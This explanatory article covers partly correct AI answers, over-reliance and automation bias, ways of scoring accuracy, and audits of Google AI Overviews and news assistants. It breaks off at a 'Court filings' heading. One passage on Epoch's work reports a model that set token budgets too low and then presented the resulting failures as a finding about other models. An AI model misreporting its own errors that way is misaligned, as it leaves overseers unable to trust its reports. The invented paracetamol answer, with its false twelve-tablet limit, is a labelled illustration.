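# Partly correct AI answers and the risks of over-relying on them

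## What partly correct answers and over-reliance are

AI systems often give partly correct answers, which are right in most respects but contain a false claim, a harmful omission or a citation to a source that does not support them. People over-rely on AI when they accept output that is wrong, or check it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Psychologists and engineers studied over-reliance on autopilots and control systems decades before anyone could ask a machine questions in plain English. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have linked the two subjects because they produce long, well-written answers on almost any topic, and much of what those answers contain is true.

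Suppose someone with a bad back asks a chatbot about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), and nine of the ten statements in its reply are correct. It says that the drug relieves pain and lowers fever but does little for inflammation, that people can take it with or without food, and that it is gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen. It also says that an adult dose is one or two 500-milligram tablets, that doses should be at least four hours apart, that an overdose damages the liver, and that many cold and flu remedies contain the drug too. The tenth statement, that an adult may take up to twelve tablets a day, is wrong and dangerous, because the usual maximum is eight in 24 hours.

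This answer is invented, and its last statement is false. The usual adult limit is eight tablets a day, or four grams. The false limit of twelve is consistent with the answer's correct figures, since two tablets every four hours adds up to twelve a day. A reader in constant pain who follows the answer will take 50% more than the limit, perhaps for days, and the drug can injure the liver.

If the chatbot had put the limit at twelve hundred tablets, the error would have been far larger but much safer, because almost any reader would disbelieve it and check the leaflet in the box. A wrong answer does harm only when someone acts on it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the same point about industrial machinery, saying that "automatic systems should fail obviously." The nine true statements also make the false one harder to catch. A careful reader who looks up three of the ten at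 random has a 70% chance of missing the false one, and will then probably trust the answer more than before.

Not every partly correct answer is dangerous. If the false statement had been about the year paracetamol first went on sale, the answer would still have helped the reader overall. The harm depends on which statement is wrong, which a score of "90% correct" doesn't show.

### Four forms of partial correctness

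The paracetamol answer has a false claim among true ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, deliberately produced errors of this kind for an experiment with 77 people. Their chatbot's summary of a 700-word science article changed small details, such as replacing "particulates" with "cells" in a description of what sneezing flushes out. The chatbot also helped plan a trip to Copenhagen, but gave wrong admission prices and included attractions that are not in the city. For a third task, ranking survival equipment, the researchers chose a wrong order that avoided "obvious absurdity", since an error that everyone spots can't be used to study over-reliance.

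An answer can also do harm through what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. If the paracetamol answer lost both its false limit and its warning about cold remedies, the eight remaining statements would be true, but a reader with flu might take the tablets on top of a cold remedy and double the dose without realising it. Omissions seem to be the more common cause of serious errors in medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist. Following the recommendations directly carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) used another AI model to score harm by omission and harm by commission separately. All six models it tested did worse on omission. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading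 model of late 2025, averaged 0.87 for omission and 0.27 for commission. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI drafts of clinical notes often left out something as routine as how long the patient had had symptoms.

A third kind of fault lies in the support for an answer rather than the answer itself. Suppose the true statement about ibuprofen and the stomach came with a link to a page that never discusses the stomach. Believing the statement does the reader no harm, but the link doesn't help them check it, and they will probably trust the next link more than they should. Researchers call an answer grounded when its cited sources support what it states. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists citations among the features through which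 language models mimic experts, so a link may raise confidence even in readers who never open it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that an AI system's conclusion can also be correct while its stated reasons are wrong, or the other way round.

Finally, a system may be right in most cases but wrong in a particular one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser that judged the asking price of a used car as either "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". A reader can't separate a one-word verdict into true and false parts. The researchers picked the cars so that the adviser was right on exactly 75% of them. A buyer who knew that figure would know how far to trust the adviser in general, but not whether its verdict on a particular car was right.

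### Measuring reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust because reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude. A nurse who distrusts a tool but copies its dose into the chart because the ward is busy has relied on it, while a nurse who trusts the tool but ignores its dose has not.

When advice is simply right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it, every decision falls into one of four cells. The figures come from the simplest condition in Mishra and colleagues' study, in which 60 people each judged 16 cars with only the adviser's overall verdict to help them. Each figure is a percentage of all their decisions.

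| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 50.8 | 24.2 | 75.0 |
| Advice wrong | 14.1 | 10.9 | 25.0 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, here 14.1 ÷ 25.0, or about 56%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject, here 24.2 ÷ 75.0, or about 32%. As a share of all decisions, however, rejecting right advice was the more common mistake (24.2% against 14.1%), because there was three times as much right advice as wrong advice.

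The table also shows why accuracy cannot be used as a measure of reliance. These participants reached the right verdict on about 62% of the cars. If they had accepted all of the AI's advice, they would have been right on 75%, but their over-reliance rate would have been 100%. Other participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This extra detail made people agree with the AI more often, but they were no better at telling when it was right. Across the conditions, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%.

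Some of that 56% must be coincidence, since a participant who ignored the adviser and tossed a coin would still have "accepted" half of the wrong advice. To separate coincidence from reliance, many researchers have people answer first, then show them the advice, then let them answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences, and Raees and Papangelis list them all. If someone starts with a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, the older way of scoring counts this as over-reliance. A newer one excludes every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since the advice cannot have changed the person's mind. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older method and ten the newer, so two published "over-reliance rates" may not measure the same thing.

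Under-reliance can be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, teams with a right first answer gave it up for wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) is about ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot still has her training, her supervisors and her peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. This argument is sound when the user has a decent alternative to the chatbot. For a patient alone at home who dismisses correct advice to go to hospital, under-reliance could be the deadlier error.

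### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) restates for clinicians who work with AI. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, someone might take twelve tablets because a chatbot said to, even with the leaflet open on the table. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. They might never think to ask about a cold remedy, for instance, because the chatbot gave no warning.

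Errors of commission fall in the "wrong, accepted" cell of the table. Errors of omission may not fall in any cell, since there was no advice to accept or reject, and a researcher who counts only acceptances will miss them. Automation research uses "omission" for something the human failed to do, while the medical benchmarks use it for something missing from the model's answer, which can easily cause the human's omission.

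This research began with studies of process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves human operators to monitor the equipment, which people do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and operators stop monitoring properly once the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. In the 1990s, researchers who studied decision aids for pilots divided the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and commission. When Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), most researchers still treated complacency (monitoring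 a system too little) and automation bias as separate matters. They proposed a single model of both based on attention, in which complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

### What fluent text changes

A pressure gauge gives one reading, and an operator who doubts it can check another gauge. The paracetamol answer contains ten claims, all in the same confident tone, and a reader can't tell from the wording that the tenth is weaker than the rest.

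Measures that record only whether a user accepted or rejected an answer work poorly when the answer is partly correct. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept one part of an answer and reject another, or trust its general direction while doubting a particular fact. One solution is to treat each claim as a separate piece of advice. Someone who accepts all of the paracetamol answer has then accepted nine right claims and one wrong one, so their under-reliance rate is zero and their over-reliance rate is 100%. Liu and colleagues do something similar in their summary and travel tasks, where they score over-reliance as the share of planted errors still present in the participant's finished work. Some cases are hard to classify even with this method. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who agrees with a chatbot's argument for option A and then chooses B has relied on it, but they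 leave the question open.

Fluency also seems to make errors harder to see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer of the errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more plausible and better written. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" and not truth engines. Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, since the text itself contains nothing odd. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) notes that incomplete answers, like wrong ones, can look authoritative. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), chatbot advice differs from older automated advice in two ways. It comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it sounds the same on every subject, including those the user can't check. An engineer who would immediately catch a wrong beam load may believe a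 wrong drug dose from the same chatbot.

Text has an advantage over a dial because it can include reasons, which a reader can test. In the used-car experiment, however, Mishra and colleagues found that the benefit was limited. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without one (40.0%).

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

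How often AI answers are partly wrong and how people respond to those errors are separate questions. Researchers can measure an error rate with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and audits of tools in public use, but these don't show how many of the errors a reader would have caught. Incident records and surveys can show that some errors go uncaught, but they usually don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong, so they can't provide a rate. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how much checking would be worth a user's time, given assumptions about the time and effort it takes. The most direct way to measure the over-reliance rate, among both professionals and the public, is through experiments in which researchers know which advice is wrong. To find out whether the errors will go away, researchers can put the same questions to successive versions of a model.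 They can also run trials of warnings and confidence displays to test whether these help users cope better with the errors that remain.

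## How partial correctness is scored

The paracetamol answer, with its nine true statements and one dangerous false one, can score 0%, 33% or 90%, depending on the marking method. It scores 0% if any error fails the whole answer, and 90% if the score is the share of statements that are true. A third method uses a list of points that a good answer should cover, with more marks for the important ones. Suppose the correct daily limit is worth 10 marks, the warning about cold remedies 8, liver damage and the four-hour gap 5 each, and the advice about food 2, with 10 marks deducted for a limit that is too high. The answer then scores 8 + 5 + 5 + 2 − 10 = 10 out of 30, or 33%.

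The three methods also disagree about what happens when the chatbot leaves things out.

| Version of the answer | Free of false statements? | True statements | Weighted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | No | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Without the false limit | Yes | 9 of 9 (100%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Without the false limit or the cold-remedy warning | Yes | 8 of 8 (100%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

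Removing the warning makes the answer worse for a reader with flu, but the first two methods still give it a perfect score. The weighted list lowers the score, but it puts the last version only seven points above one that could cause an overdose. Such a small gap is hard to defend, and different weights would change it.

### All-or-nothing marking

AutomationBench tests AI agents on 600 office tasks in fields such as sales, finance and human resources, and scores the same runs in two ways. According to EvalScope's *automation bench*, a guide to running the test, partial credit is the fraction of checks that a run satisfies, while the pass rate counts only runs that satisfy all of them. A run that passes nine of ten checks but sends the invoice to the wrong customer would get 90% partial credit and would not count towards the pass rate.

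All-or-nothing marking makes sense when one fault spoils the whole job, but it gives even very good models low scores. GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI, covers 100 professional documents, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, passes a task only if the response meets every criterion. In September the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks. If each document comes with one task, there are about 13 criteria per task, and a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 34% of the tasks. A model that answered a third of the tasks perfectly and failed every criterion on the rest would score nearly the same.

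For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks that its staff do, and people graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. In the November results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the full standard on any task, so both would score zero under all-or-nothing marking. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Depending on the measure, someone choosing between them could accurately be told that they are about equal, that Claude is well ahead, or that neither can do the job.

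*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with older models, in which the two leaders also averaged 65%. Their output met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee, and these may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague would have had to notice the mistake and redo the analysis, however good the rest of the report was.

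Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that a model can already do makes a score of zero on the remaining tasks less surprising.

### Marking claim by claim

Almost any biography of several paragraphs will contain a mistake, so all-or-nothing marking would fail nearly every model that wrote one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposes splitting the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and scoring it by the share that Wikipedia supports. Biographies by the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%.

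This is far more informative than a pass or a fail, but the score gives every claim equal weight, so padding can raise it. If the chatbot added ten trivial truths about paracetamol to its answer, the score would rise from 90% to 95% and the reader would be in just as much danger. The score also depends on how the marker splits the text. The statement that the drug relieves pain and lowers fever but does little for inflammation could count as one claim or three. A claim can also lose necessary context when the marker separates it from its sentence. For example, "the maximum is eight tablets" is true for adults, but that dose would be dangerous for a toddler.

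*VeriFact* (2025) is meant to fix some of this. Its method restores missing context to the claims, and its benchmark includes reference lists of facts that an answer should contain. Researchers can then measure both recall, the share of those facts that the answer includes, and precision, the share of the answer's claims that are true. The version of the paracetamol answer with eight true statements has perfect precision and poor recall. GDP.pdf's 1,275 criteria, in use in 2026, go further because markers start from what a response should contain rather than from what the model wrote.

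Even when the score per claim is very high, many long answers contain an error. If each claim is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims has no errors with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 claims that are each right 98% of the time, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Chance that each claim is right | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
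| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

For 95% of 20-claim answers to be free of error, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Errors in real answers are correlated. A chatbot that mixes up two drugs, for example, will probably get several facts wrong in a row. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false, precision is 98% however the errors are distributed. But the number of answers with no errors is 60 if each false claim is in a different answer, and 98 if the false claims fill two answers. The second case is much safer, since an answer that is wrong from start to finish is easier to notice.

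### Weighting errors by severity

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies using weighted lists of criteria like the invented one for paracetamol. Physicians wrote the criteria for its 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good reply should avoid. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Because the criteria are weighted, a reply loses more marks for omitting a warning than for omitting a pleasantry.

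Because points can offset each other, a reply can contain a dangerous mistake and make up the lost points by being thorough about everything else, which is roughly what the paracetamol answer does. The average score over thousands of conversations doesn't show how often this happens.

One solution is to let a serious error cancel all other credit. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which has 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three judges marks the work criterion by criterion, but a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an invention that matters to the task. Someone still has to judge how serious an invention must be to count as material.

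Severity weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in 1,000 claims model A gets ten dates wrong and model B gets one drug dose wrong. If a wrong dose counts as five wrong dates, B is better, with 5 penalty points against A's 10. If it counts as a hundred, B is ten times worse. The right weight depends on the user. A historian of medicine might well prefer B, while a nurse should prefer A. A single published score can't suit both, so the list of errors is more useful than the total.

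### Repeated runs

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If a model succeeds on 90% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds on all of five tries is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Researchers call the first measure pass^k and the second pass@k, where *k* is the number of tries. Pass@k is reasonable for code when good tests can pick out the version that works. Someone who asks about drug doses and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one needs pass^k.

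The 59% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the runs are independent. A model could also reach 90% by always answering the same nine questions out of ten correctly and always failing the tenth, in which case it would get all five runs right on 90% of the questions. Only repeating the same questions can show which kind of model it is.

Users rarely repeat a question word for word. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as word limits, and made ten variants of each. Some variants rephrased the request, some added a harmless extra instruction, and others changed a detail such as the number of words. Their measure, reliable@10, gives credit only if the model passes all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models they tested, scored 95.9% on the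 original prompts. Its reliable@10 was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. If the variants were as easy as the originals and the failures were independent, it would have been about 66%, so GPT-5's failures seem to have clustered on particular prompts. Failures can also look arbitrary. In a pilot with a smaller model, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts.

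### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

A model can avoid some errors by saying "I don't know". Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives no credit for such abstention, so a model that guesses can only gain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this has encouraged models, and the companies that train them, to attempt everything. The AA-Omniscience test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics at its launch, and it reports three measures:

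- accuracy, which is right answers divided by all questions
- hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined
- net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, shows that a model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported its accuracy on the original version of the test as 67.2%, the highest the firm had measured, and its hallucination rate as 72.6%. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Out of every 1,000, it got 672 right, about 24 partly right and 238 wrong, and declined 66. The hallucination rate is high because the 238 wrong answers are measured against only the 328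 questions it didn't get fully right. Subtracting the 23.8% it got wrong from the 67.2% it got right gives a net score of 43.4. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, it was a point behind GPT-6 Astra, a less accurate model.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. Fable 5.1's rate was 72.6%, though about 25% of its answers (238 of 934) were false. A model that answers most questions correctly can still have a high hallucination rate if it gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest.

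The opposite case is a model that gets few answers right but usually declines to answer the other questions. One example is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model whose hallucination rate of 8% is among the lowest on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis replaced the earlier test with this version in October 2026, leaving out questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads v1.1 on accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Its net score is 12 points below its accuracy because it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. For most purposes Fable 5.2 is still the more useful of the two models. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have beaten all but three of the models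 when the test launched in 2025.

The net score combines knowledge and caution, and it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, guessing would raise the expected score only above 90%. A 50% threshold is far too low for questions about drug doses, though it is fine for a pub quiz.

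### Calibration and discrimination

Abstention is a crude signal of doubt, because the model either answers or doesn't. A system can also attach a confidence figure to each answer, and a useful figure needs two separate properties. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

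| System | Confidence in its 80 right answers | Confidence in its 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all | 80% for all |
| B | 99% for all | 95% for all |
| C | 90% for 72, 40% for 8 | 90% for 8, 40% for 12 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. System B is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 98% when only 80% of its answers are right. But its discrimination is perfect, so a user who learned that "95%" from this system means "wrong" could catch every error. A new user would probably take the 95% literally and catch none.

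System C is calibrated too, because 72 of its 80 answers at 90% confidence are right, as are 8 of its 20 answers at 40%. Someone who checked only the answers at 40% would find 12 of the system's 20 errors. Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On this measure, A scores 0.5, the same as chance, C scores 0.75 and B scores 1.

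### Errors in the tests and the graders

All of these scores assume that the marker knows the right answer. One question in SVAMP, a set of primary-school maths problems, says that someone has 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags, then asks how many bags there are. The answer key gives 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 loses the mark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found this error when they cleaned up samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. In the reading-comprehension tests, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions, some of which were ambiguous or made no sense. Their method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key, so the true numbers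 are probably higher.

Bad questions lower scores and can also hide real mistakes. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 95%. Developers who know this tend to retire a test once models reach that level, assuming the remaining errors are the test's fault. Vendrow and colleagues found that on most of these benchmarks, bad questions caused more than half of the failures, but the rest were real mistakes by the models. For example, most of the early 2025 models they tested failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it got full of ink". The models answered that the pen, not the coffee, got full of ink.

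Harder tests have the same problem. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its four main tiers, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. A flawed test can evidently still show which model is better while being a poor guide to how often a model is wrong, which users need to know when deciding how much to check. Epoch also reviews other benchmarks, and in October it rated one new benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge four others for lack of information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

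Models may also have seen the questions during training. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original AA-Omniscience questions and kept the rest private. On v1.1, the average difference between 86 models' net scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points, so leaked questions don't seem to have inflated the scores much.

The grader can be wrong as well. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers. RAND has tested five ways of building such a grader, including one that works from a single marking scheme and one that splits the scheme into separate criteria. AI graders can be very good at narrow checks. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to look for faulty test prompts, and it caught 898 of the 900 they had deliberately spoiled. AI graders do much worse when the marking calls for judgement. In *Contemporary AI lacks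 the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers, on matters such as novelty and feasibility. AI graders' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists', though a grader that judges research ideas poorly may still be able to check simple facts such as dates. In Epoch's study of real work, however, models also preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that makes them less reliable as graders.

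Small grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 claims are false, and an AI grader catches 90% of the false claims but also wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 18 false claims and 49 true ones, for a reported error rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. If the next model makes half as many errors, the reported rate will fall only to just under 6%.

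## Audits, records and surveys of AI tools in use

Google places AI Overviews, short answers from its Gemini models, above many search results, so people read them without choosing to ask an AI. *The New York Times* had Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building and checking AI models, measure how often these answers are right. Search Engine Land reported that in 4,326 searches, the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same months, the links in the answers became less likely to support them.

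### Google's AI Overviews

The searches were questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of any overview that appeared, and downloaded the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then judged whether the linked passages supported each claim.

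In this audit, an overview counts as "correct" if it answers the question asked, even if it gets other details wrong. If someone asks when a bridge opened, an overview that gives the right year but the wrong architect is correct. "Fully supported" is a much stricter standard because every claim in the overview must be supported. For Gemini 3, Oumi could judge both correctness and support in 1,609 overviews.

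| Gemini 3 overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The comparison between the two models rests on much less data, because only 158 questions produced a usable overview in both rounds. Of these 158 overviews, the share that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight overviews, and the share that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder reported the last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. The rise in correct answers with unsupported claims is too big to put down to chance. It is less certain to hold for other overviews, because Oumi kept only those whose links all led to a specific passage that its program could find.

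An unsupported claim may still be true. The linked passage might describe the bridge's architect, with the opening date two paragraphs further down the same page. HallOumi++ would mark the date as unsupported because Oumi gave it only the passage, but a patient reader who clicked the link would find it. The audit therefore probably overstates how often such a reader would fail to confirm an answer. It better reflects what people see if they read only the linked passage.

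An AI judge also makes some errors. Oumi's staff checked HallOumi's verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found no wrongly flagged claims. At about three claims per overview, that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm on one claim in 25, which would wrongly mark down about one overview in nine. Even that error rate couldn't explain why more than half of the correct overviews failed.

Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". Webb reports that a Google spokesperson objected to SimpleQA because its questions are unlike real searches and some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers its own version, which has checked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. This reasonably answers the complaint about wrong answers, although three points would be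 a third of a 9% error rate. It doesn't address the complaint about real searches, since Google's version has the same kind of question.

That complaint matters most for the audit's best-known number. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* quotes the *Times* article as saying that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, shows one way to reach that figure. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. If half of them produce an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, that makes 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. The 50% is an assumption, and the 9% comes from a test of hard trivia questions.

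Nobody outside Google knows the right figures for ordinary searches. Many people type in the name of a shop or a website, and an overview is unlikely to get that wrong. Others ask about things that change from day to day, and those questions may be harder than any in SimpleQA, where the answers are fixed. Changing the two assumptions gives these numbers of wrong answers an hour, in millions.

| Searches that produce an overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
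|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Even the mildest combination gives more than a million wrong answers an hour, so "millions" is plausible. But almost any error rate would look alarming when multiplied by 5 trillion. For someone deciding whether to believe an overview, the useful figure is the error rate on questions like theirs. The total also counts everything Google's system wrote, including answers that nobody read or believed and answers that made no difference.

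### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used human judges for a similar audit of news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the broadcasters didn't pick them for difficulty. A team of 271 journalists then judged 2,709 answers to these questions, and several hundred answers to local questions, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

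The journalists rated each answer on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. They could find no issues, some issues or significant issues on each. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that "could materially mislead the reader", while minor slips counted as "some issues". A significant issue appeared on at least one criterion in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of either severity.

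The 45% covers answers with a significant issue of any kind, so an accurate answer that cited no sources would count towards it. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Many people have since read the 45% as the share of answers that were wrong. Even DW, one of the participating broadcasters, wrote in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* announcement that assistants "misrepresent news content in 45% of cases".

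The raw counts in the study's appendix show that, leaving quotations aside, the journalists judged 50% of the answers completely accurate, 31% slightly inaccurate and 17% significantly inaccurate. The ranking of the assistants also changes depending on which column is compared.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy, quotations aside |
|---|---|---|---|
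| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall, but its faults were mostly in its links, and it had the fewest serious factual errors. Readers would have been slightly better off with Gemini than with ChatGPT if they never opened a link, but much worse off if they wanted to check the answer.

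The subject of the question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for the question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did badly on stories that had changed quickly, even after those stories had settled, and they often gave out-of-date facts. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April. That contradiction is easy to notice, but the error in Gemini's answer to the BBC about disposable vapes was harder to catch. It said that buying them would become illegal, when the new law banned only selling and supplying them.

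The judges worked for organizations that want AI companies to answer for how they use news, so they weren't neutral. Hiding the assistants' names protects the ranking of the four products from bias, but the judges could still have been too harsh on all four. As a safeguard, the project teams rechecked every significant issue to see whether the evidence was clear. The wording of the questions may also have affected the results, because each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add.

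The BBC had run an earlier round alone in December 2024, and in its own results the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The comparison is also rough because the BBC had used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round, and the second round had fewer questions on developing stories.

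These numbers date from the middle of 2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the same 45% and 31% to report the EBU's case for new rules on AI and news in July 2026. Although the numbers are a sound measure of the free assistants tested, they are a poor guide to the error rate of the assistants people use now.

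### Court filings

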